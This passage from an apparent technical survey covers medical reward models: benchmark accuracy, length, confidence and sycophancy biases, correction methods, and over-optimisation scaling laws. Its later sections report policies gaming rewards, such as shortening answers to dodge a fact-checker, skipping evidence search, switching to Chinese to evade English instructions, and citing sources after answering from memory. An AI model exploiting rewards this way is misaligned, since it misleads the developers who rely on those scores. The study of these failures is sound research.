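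The reward model started from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and made one pass over the medical pairs and three general datasets. For the test set, the researchers held back 1,000 pairs and gave them to three annotators with at least three years of research experience in biomedicine, who could look up the facts. They kept the 777 pairs on which at least two annotators agreed and sorted them into four groups:

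- In 238 easy pairs, the accepted answer came from GPT-4 and the rejected one from a weaker model.
- In 196 hard pairs, both answers had scores at or near the top.
- In 180 pairs, the answers had the same length but clearly different scores.
- In 163 pairs, the annotators had overruled GPT-4.

The table shows pairwise accuracy. PairRM reads both answers together, while the other models score one answer at a time.

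| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Same length | GPT-4 overruled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 90.3 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 75.1 |
| Eurus-RM | 89.5 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| FsfairX | 92.9 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| PairRM | 95.8 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| UltraMedical | 94.1 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 80.5 |

Medical training made no difference on the hard pairs, where the UltraMedical model got 144 right and UltraRM got 145. Most of the UltraMedical model's lead comes from pairs whose answers are the same length, where it got 16 more right than the best general model with a scalar head. The general models may have relied more on length, which doesn't help with those pairs. The average accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the UltraMedical model's two-point lead over PairRM could be due to chance.

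The 94.1% accuracy on easy pairs may overstate how well the reward model judges answers. GPT-4 wrote every accepted answer in that group, so a model that had learned only to recognise GPT-4's style would score very well. The reward model could have learned this style in training, because GPT-4 also supplied the labels and may have favoured its own answers.

The annotators overruled GPT-4's label on 21% of the pairs they kept. If GPT-4 made mistakes at a similar rate in the training data, hundreds of thousands of labels were wrong. The reward model still agreed with the annotators on 77.3% of the pairs where they had overruled GPT-4. Some of GPT-4's errors probably varied from one question to the next and cancelled out in training, but systematic errors would remain.

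The test also provides little evidence about safety. Annotators were asked to look for accurate, useful and harmless answers, but their instructions described harmlessness as "generally always the case". The published results include no separate figure for dangerous answers.

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among sampled answers to multiple-choice medical questions. They compared it with a majority vote, which takes the most common final choice among ten sampled answers. The table shows average accuracy on nine medical tests for policies with supervised training only.

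| Policy | One answer | Majority vote | UltraMedical reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no medical training | 68.6 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 62.9 |
| 8B, medical data | 75.2 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| 8B, medical and general data | 75.9 | 78.4 | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| 70B, no medical training | 82.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| 70B, medical data | 84.6 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| 70B, medical and general data | 84.3 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 |

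The UltraMedical reward model did slightly better than majority voting with the 8-billion-parameter medical policies, but 0.9 to 1.6 points worse with the 70-billion-parameter ones, probably because a small reward model can't detect all the mistakes of a much more capable policy. The general reward model did worse than the UltraMedical one. For both policies without medical training, the answers it chose were less accurate than a single answer from the policy.

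A majority vote needs answers that a program can count, such as the letters A to D. Free-text replies to the warfarin patient can't be counted this way, so it matters less there that the reward model did worse than a vote. But the result suggests that a reward model should have at least as much medical knowledge as the policy whose answers it scores.

### Medical tests since 2024

Later work has improved the preference labels more than the reward models' accuracy. For example, ProMedical's rubrics raised accuracy on the UltraMedical test by about three points at most.

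Other researchers have trained reward models that score each step of an answer's reasoning. Zheng and colleagues tested one of these, Med-PRM-Reward, on reasoning with planted errors. It flagged 79.8% of the faulty steps but also about 60% of the sound ones. Five medical language models prompted for the same task accepted 76.5% of the sound steps on average but flagged only a third of the faulty ones. A developer could accept many false alarms if a clinician reviewed each one, but using the scores as a training reward would penalise a great deal of correct reasoning.

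In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended testing to questions about medical images, such as scans and tissue slides. They collected 1,026 questions covering 13 parts of the body and sampled two answers to each from a pool of twelve models. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality, with no separate criterion for safety.

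The best of 32 models, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the doctors 68.9% of the time. Five models built for medicine agreed with them between 51.3% and 57.8% of the time, not far above guessing. However, nearly all of the 32 were general or medical language models that the researchers prompted to compare two answers, so the results provide little evidence about scalar reward models.

Ding and colleagues also trained two judges from Qwen2-VL-7B, neither with a scalar head. The original model had scored 52.2%. The judge trained on a larger model's responses scored 57.5%, and the one trained with DPO, on pairs in which the larger model's answer was always the accepted one, scored 54.9%. They call the improvement substantial, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model of the same size, scored 65.0% without this training.

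### Length and formatting

Average accuracy doesn't show how a reward model reaches its decisions. A model that favours long answers can do well on a test in which good answers happen to be long, but fail when the long answer is dangerous. Researchers look for such shortcuts by splitting the test pairs into groups or by changing one feature of an answer at a time.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits the original RewardBench by whether the accepted answer is longer or shorter than the rejected one. FsfairX, one of the general models in the UltraMedical test, got 95.1% of pairs right when the accepted answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. Harder pairs in the second group can't explain much of this difference, because a reward model with 70 billion parameters got 96.7% and 95.7% on the same two groups.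 FsfairX also did better when the accepted answer had more exclamation marks than the rejected one, getting 90.8% right compared with 71.1% when it had fewer.

RM-Bench, another general test, directly measures whether reward models favour style over content. In its easy pairs the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the worse answer does. Answers A and B to the warfarin patient would be a hard pair. FsfairX judged 88.4% of the easy pairs correctly but only 49.8% of the hard ones, which is no better than guessing.

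The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(q,a) = r(q,a) - 0.001 \times \text{number of characters}$$

Answer B is about 740 characters longer than A, so the penalty moves A up by about 0.7 relative to B. But A would also gain 0.08 by leaving out its last sentence, about having clotting checked. Another method, locally weighted regression, estimates how scores rise with length across a set of answers and subtracts that trend.

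Shinoda and colleagues proposed a more selective correction that changes less than 2% of all neurons (individual units in the network) and needs no retraining. They looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with an answer's length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question, exclamation marks or bold text. When the reward model scores an answer, their program sets each of these neurons to its typical value. The table shows the results for FsfairX.

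| Correction | RewardBench, longer answer accepted | RewardBench, shorter answer accepted | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Locally weighted regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| Neuron replacement | 95.3 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 49.0 |

The paper emphasises that neuron replacement avoids the trade-off between easy and hard pairs. For FsfairX, it did so mainly by changing very little, and the bias towards length remained. It helped a second reward model slightly more, raising its accuracy on hard pairs from 45.7% to 47.6%. The length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy by about ten points on hard pairs and lowered it by six on easy ones. Locally weighted regression reversed the bias, so the model did better when the plainer answer was the right one.

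Developers can also overcorrect for a reward model's bias towards long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. For each problem they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words and with a padded version of that correct answer, of about 477 words. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, more often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

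Overcorrecting for length bias could be particularly harmful in medicine. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, and a reward model that penalises length could train the policy to leave out warnings. But clinicians may favour longer answers, and those in the MedArena study by Wu and colleagues favoured bold text, so a reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour these features again.

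### Removing a direction from the score

Fein and colleagues corrected the scores by changing the representation that the scalar head reads. For length, they averaged the representations of the padded correct answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that stands for padding. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of every answer:

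$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot h)\,\mathbf{p}$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 for complete removal. Because the scalar head is a weighted sum with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the new score is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot h)(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})$$

The correction is therefore large only if the answer has the feature and the head gives it weight. In the earlier two-feature example, the head gave −2 for recommending an NSAID and +0.5 for headings. Removing the direction for headings lowers answer B from −1.5 to −2 and leaves answer A at 0.

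The method worked well on the older model, where the correlation between score and length on *RewardBench 2* fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five models each chose among 64 answers to a mathematics problem, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the directions for length, position and uncertainty together had the same effect. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than five points, which is a generous limit for medical use.

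### Confident tone and agreement with the user

The same study tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A reasonable reward model would rank a direct correct answer first and a direct wrong answer last, with the hedged versions in between. All five models instead preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

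This bias could affect advice such as "check with a pharmacist first", but the researchers tested expressions of doubt, not referrals. Removing the direction for uncertainty reduced the bias in all five models without lowering average accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. The corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first.

A second test added a confidence label ("low", "medium" or "high") to each answer. A well-calibrated reward model should score correct answers highest with the "high" label and wrong answers highest with the "low" label. The table shows the correlation between the highest-scoring label and correctness for three of the models, all with 8 billion parameters.

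| Reward model | Unchanged | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Qwen3 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Allen Institute, from Llama 3.1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Fully removing the preference for confidence doubled the correlation for the first model but cut it by more than half for the other two. In those two models, the preference evidently contained useful information about whether the answer was right. A developer therefore has to tune how much of the preference to remove for each reward model, which requires answers known to be correct or incorrect.

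Agreement with the user was the hardest bias to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The reward models then scored the wrong answer higher 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. In the warfarin example, the patient might add "I was going to take ibuprofen". Test questions rarely include such remarks, so a reward model could judge the plain question correctly and still score answer B higher when the patient has already suggested it.

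Linear removal could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. The Allen Institute's model sided with the user 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58.3% when the user was wrong. Patients are often right about their own symptoms and history, so a medical reward model shouldn't ignore what they say.

### Law, finance and science

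Law is the closest comparison with medicine. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote criteria for each task, the answers were scored using rules or a language model, and a person checked every pair. In a second check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79.2% of the time.

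| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | General scalar model | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on 39,000 legal pairs | Legal scalar model | 73.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama-3.1-8B | General scalar model | 70.9 |

The Skywork model built on Llama had the top score on *RewardBench 2*, 84.1% against 78.4% for the version built on Qwen, but the Qwen version did better on Chinese law. The two had the same training recipe, so the reversal is probably due to their base models. *RewardBench 2* also reports that, among the reward models trained for the paper, starting from a base model that was good at mathematics mattered more for judging mathematics than the choice of preference data. A medical team should therefore test different base models on medical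 knowledge before it collects more preference pairs.

Specialised training helped less consistently in law than in UltraMedical. Huang and colleagues sampled six answers to each question, had GPT-5.2 score them against a reference answer, and paired the best with the worst. After Bradley–Terry training on these pairs, Qwen3-8B was less accurate than when it was only prompted to compare the answers. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 65.8% to 72.6%, but training on just the 6,000 pairs from one source raised it to 73.0%, so adding the other 33,000 did not improve accuracy. Pairing the best answer with the worst may have made the pairs too easy to teach fine distinctions.

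Accuracy on *LegalRewardBench* predicted how well judges chose answers on two other legal tests. Ten judges each chose the best of four answers to 100 questions from those tests, and the scores of their chosen answers had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their benchmark accuracy. The weakest judge, a scalar model with 67.0% accuracy, chose answers that scored slightly lower than a single sampled answer. The general reward model had done the same with some of the medical policies.

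Scalar models are no longer clearly ahead on general tests either. *RightDiff* (November 2026) describes a judge that writes out the differences between two answers before judging them. It averaged 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, above the leading open scalar models and the best proprietary judge (79.6%). Unlike a scalar model, such a judge has to generate text for every comparison.

The evidence from finance concerns bad labels and doesn't compare general with specialised models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports on reward models trained on 1,000 harmful pairs from either finance or medicine. The model trained on financial pairs scored the harmful answer higher in 97% of medical test pairs. The one trained on medical pairs did so in 83% of financial and 97% of legal pairs, but in only 55% of pairs about relationships. A developer who adds general or financial data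 to a medical dataset needs to check those labels too, because a small set of consistently harmful labels can affect medical scores.

*Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) argues that general reward models adapt poorly to scientific writing because their developers optimise them for benchmarks that don't include it, and that automatically written criteria are mostly superficial. The legal results partly support the second claim. When the judges wrote their own criteria before comparing the answers, GPT-4o gained 1.3 points, but Kimi-K2.5 lost 8.8.

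Outside information helped much more. A reference answer raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the legal pairs from 80.5% to 88.7%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%. *SCI-PRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to biology, chemistry and physics, using a reward model that checks each step of an answer with scientific tools. An ordinary scalar model has only the question, the answer and whatever its base model has learned. For the warfarin patient, giving the reward model the relevant entry from a drug reference would let it compare the ibuprofen in answer B with the warning.

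## What happens when answers are selected or trained by the score

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks typical answers, but developers who use the score mostly act on the highest-scoring answers. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and overrating becomes a more likely explanation the harder the developer searches for a high score. Training a policy on the score carries the same risk and can also push the policy towards answers unlike any the labellers saw.

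### Choosing from more and more answers

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to the warfarin patient recommend ibuprofen. The reward model scores eight in ten of these below every safe answer. The other two in ten are as polished as answer B, and it scores them above every safe answer, so overrated answers make up 2% of the total. In a test on random pairs of answers, the reward model would misorder only the 3.6% of pairs that contain one overrated answer and one safe answer. Its pairwise accuracy could therefore be as high as 96.4%.

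Best-of-N selection returns an unsafe answer if at least one of the N answers is overrated, or if all N are unsafe answers that the reward model detected:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = 1 - 0.98^N + 0.08^N$$

| Answers generated (N) | Chance that the winner recommends ibuprofen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.8% |
| 16 | 27.6% |
| 64 | 72.6% |
| 256 | 99.4% |

The share of unsafe answers falls by more than half when the reward model chooses between two answers, but nearly triples when it chooses among sixteen. A developer who tested only N = 2 would conclude that the reward model makes the policy safer. Real scores overlap more than these, so the share would grow more slowly, but it will still grow if unsafe answers are more common among the highest scores than just below them. Something similar may explain why the general reward model in the UltraMedical study sometimes chose worse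 answers than the policy gave on its first attempt.

Reinforcement learning compounds the effect. If 2% of answers are overrated, a group of eight has a 14.9% chance of containing at least one. When one answer scores higher than seven others that are tied, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation gives it a value of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, however small the lead. The update then makes answers like the top one more likely, so if that answer is overrated, the share of overrated answers grows as training continues.

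### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs with this model and used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used the smaller models to select answers or train policies, and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the 6-billion-parameter model.

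To measure how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid q)}{\pi_0(a\mid q)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the original is zero if the policy hasn't changed. It is ln 10, or 2.3, if every answer the new policy writes has become ten times as likely as before. For best-of-N selection, it is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

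With $d=\sqrt{D}$, and true quality $R$ measured relative to the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects the initial gain, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Both constants differ between the two methods. True quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N selection and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning, then falls while the learned reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, true quality under best-of-N selection would peak at N ≈ 147. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

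They consider two main causes. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell-shaped distributions, the expected true advantage of an answer is its score advantage multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality}+\text{variance of the noise}}$$

When the score's errors have the same variance as true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1 point better than average. This makes the gains smaller than they look, but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every training pair, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length has stopped helping.

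Larger reward models and more training pairs both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many pairs helped substantially, but making four passes over the same pairs was no better than making one. Policy size mattered less, since policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

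The experiment treats the large reward model's score as true quality, so it leaves out any difference between what labellers prefer and what is actually good. In medicine, clinicians' labels also miss some dangers, so true quality could peak earlier than a test against held-out labels suggests.

### What later work adds

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation either, and may have made it worse.

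Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of preference pairs can support. They propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, the developer wastes some of the information in the labels. If it is much larger, the policy can over-optimise.

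The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality, 600 to 300,000 pairs, and up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. However, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the test shows that returns diminish sharply but doesn't identify the exact formula. The proof is also less convincing than the fit, because it assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', whereas real reward models learn from features that answers share.

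If the formula holds, extra labels of the same kind bring modest gains. Going from ClinAlign's 7,034 pairs to Nemotron-Cascade's 82,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 13%. Adding random errors to a third of the labels didn't change the general pattern, but those errors were independent, whereas clinicians tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

### Reward bias substitution

A developer who knows that a reward model overrates long answers might subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this can shift the pressure to another feature that the reward model overrates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the Skywork reward model that had the top score on *RewardBench 2*. The reward was

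$$r(q,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They tried three values of $\lambda$, with four training runs of 600 steps for each. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
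| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but accuracy on open factual questions fell by 15 percentage points. Training without the penalty had left accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the drop. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the drop.

The evidence that training pressure shifted specifically to confidence is weaker. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, but 15 of those came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. The penalty may have made factual answers less accurate in some other way, with the higher confidence as a minor side effect.

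Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a test on fixed answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They construct four starting policies for which the same correction produces identical test results but different outcomes after training. This shows that such tests can fail but doesn't measure how often they do. In a survey of 30 published correction methods, they found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

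They then retested locally weighted regression on five reward models. Across all answers to a general set of questions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same question, and in those comparisons four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had previously favoured longer ones. The correlation across all answers did not show this because it mixed answers to different questions.

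Their remedy is to apply the corrected reward, then compare the resulting answers with those from the uncorrected reward. The comparison should cover true quality and several features that the correction didn't target, such as confidence and agreement with the user. For medical answers, it should also cover missing warnings.

### When every answer gets the same score

A reward can also stop guiding training because it no longer distinguishes between answers. *ConRub-Med* reports an example with a scalar reward based on rubrics rather than learned preferences. A language model marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward is the average of these marks, minus a small penalty for very long answers.

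Suppose a rubric for the warfarin patient requires the right painkiller, a warning about NSAIDs and advice about clotting checks. One answer recommends acetaminophen and mentions the checks but calls ibuprofen safe. Another recommends acetaminophen and says nothing else. The first scores +1, −1 and +1, and the second scores +1, 0 and 0, so both average 1/3 even though the first contains a dangerous error.

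The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 5,166 questions, with a group of eight answers to each question and three passes over the data. All eight answers received identical rewards in 2.80% of groups in the first pass and 7.73% in the third. By then, 85.2% of these ties were at the maximum reward. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which gives zero for every answer in a tied group, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

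They responded by splitting each tied group into four pairs and having the same language model that marked the criteria choose the better answer in each. The model compared each pair in both orders, and they used its choice in training only if it chose the same answer both times.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric reward and comparisons in tied groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical average (six tests) | 46.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 |
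| General average (three tests) | 70.6 | 63.0 | 74.3 |
| Following instructions | 87.3 | 44.4 | 74.7 |
| Difficult science questions | 42.0 | 55.9 | 59.4 |
| Writing | 82.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 |

The general average rose by 11.3 points, but almost 90% of that gain came from the instruction-following score. Training on the rubric reward had halved that score, and the comparisons recovered only part of the loss. The medical average barely changed. The comparisons produced only 120 usable preferences, in 90 of the 847 tied groups, or about 0.6% of all groups. The researchers trained each version only once, so the general gain could partly reflect chance differences between runs.

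The ties are better evidence of a general weakness in scalar rewards. An average doesn't show which criteria an answer met, and a score with a maximum can't separate answers that have all reached it. Learned rewards rarely tie exactly because they can take almost any value, but this can conceal the problem. If four answers score 2.00 and four score 2.01, dividing by the standard deviation makes that gap count as much as a gap between 0 and 5, so training follows differences that may be pure noise.

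### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

The usual protection against over-optimisation subtracts a KL penalty from the reward:

$$r(q,a)-c\log\frac{\pi(a\mid q)}{\pi_0(a\mid q)}$$

A larger $c$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy drifted but didn't improve true quality at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer still has to find where true quality peaks, for example by having clinicians judge samples at several points in training.

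KL divergence is also a poor measure of harm. If a policy recommends ibuprofen in 10% of its answers to the warfarin question, training it to do so every time requires a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats on that question, about the same as choosing the best of 26 answers. A change on one question would barely affect the average over thousands. The penalty discourages strange text that the starting policy would almost never write, but it does much less to prevent mistakes that the policy already makes. Factual accuracy still fell in the training runs with a length penalty, even though they also included a KL penalty.

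### More reward models and fresh labels

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. In the best-of-N example, suppose a second reward model also misses 20% of the unsafe answers, but its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Unsafe answers that both models miss would then make up only 0.4% of all answers. If the developer ranks answers by the lower score, the chance of an unsafe winner among sixteen falls from 27.6% to 6.2%, but it rises to 22.6% at N = 64. If both models learned from labellers who overlooked the same danger, the second may add nothing. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", meaning the exploitation of a reward's flaws.

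Collecting new preference pairs addresses the cause more directly. When a policy writes answers unlike those in the training data, the developer can have people label these answers and retrain the reward model on those labels. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting training into $k$ such rounds would raise final quality by $\beta d\log k$, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

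*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, each with labels for answers to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model again provided the labels in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, though part of that advantage may come from having more pairs. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was also more reliable than continuing from the latest one, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

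The policy in these experiments had only 410 million parameters, so gains may level off at a different point for larger policies. A round of 1,000 medical pairs would be affordable, at about $2,160 based on ClinAlign's cost per pair. The harder problem is that a policy trained on clinicians' choices may have learned to write errors that clinicians miss. Clinicians could then approve the same errors in the new pairs unless they have more time or better tools than before.

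### Fact-checkers and answer keys as rewards

A separate fact-checker can look for errors that the preference score misses. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used such a checker as part of the reward for a medical policy that searches for evidence before it answers. The checker splits the answer into claims and labels each one as supported by the retrieved passages, contradicted by them or neutral. The reward, leaving out a penalty for bad formatting, is

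$$r = r_{\text{base}}(1+\varphi)$$

The base reward measures agreement with a reference answer and includes a small term for length. Each claim scores +1 if it is supported, 0 if it is neutral and −1.5 if it is contradicted. The value $\varphi$ is the average of these scores over all claims, with each score multiplied by the checker's confidence.

The study compared four checkers using the same 7-billion-parameter policy. It measured answer quality with BERTScore, based on how similar the policy's answers were in meaning to answers written by physicians. The policy scored 0.538 before training.

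| Checker | Claims labelled as supported | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Medical language model's probabilities | 0% | 0.599 |
| Small classifier trained on medical text | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits claims, medical model labels them | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini for both steps | 86.1% | 0.591 |

The first checker labelled more than 97% of claims neutral, partly because the program cut off the retrieved passages after 256 tokens. As a result, $\varphi$ was almost always zero and added no useful signal. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of supported claims from zero to 35.7%.

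GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, but the policy learned to exploit it. Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters, because fewer claims meant fewer chances of a contradiction. The researchers added a penalty for very short answers, and average length rose to 216 characters, but the policy then stopped searching for evidence in 98% of cases. A bonus for searching restored it, but answers became shorter again. When a later set-up limited searching, the policy began to write in Chinese, which the checker's English instructions didn't cover. An instruction to answer in English stopped this.

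Ji and colleagues conclude that a checker with a moderate signal trains better policies than one with a strong signal. The quality scores barely support this, since the best checker led the one with no useful signal by only 0.001, and each result comes from a single run. They also argue that a KL penalty can't fix the problem, but the experiment they cite reduced the weight of the checker's reward instead of increasing the KL penalty. The series of shortcuts is more convincing than either claim. These shortcuts are a particular concern for the warfarin patient, because "Take acetaminophen" contains one well-supported claim and no warnings. Adding a true warning that the retrieved passages don't mention would lower $\varphi$.

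Where an answer key exists, a developer can reward correct answers directly, but the explanation may still get worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a policy that searches medical sources and cites them in its answers to exam questions. When they rewarded only the correct final answer, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. The policy had learned to answer from memory and attach citations afterwards.

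They then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if its citations supported every claim in its evidence summary. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7% without a loss of accuracy, which was 75.1%. The policy's HealthBench safety score also improved by 13.2 points. Like a safety veto, the rule prevents good claims from making up for a fabricated one. From the start, Chen and colleagues also penalised answers without any search or evidence summary, which blocked some of the shortcuts that Ji and colleagues had to close one at a time.

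This reward still needs an answer key, which the warfarin patient's question doesn't have. A developer could still apply the evidence check to such questions, but would need another way to detect missing warnings, because an incomplete answer can have a valid citation for every claim it makes.
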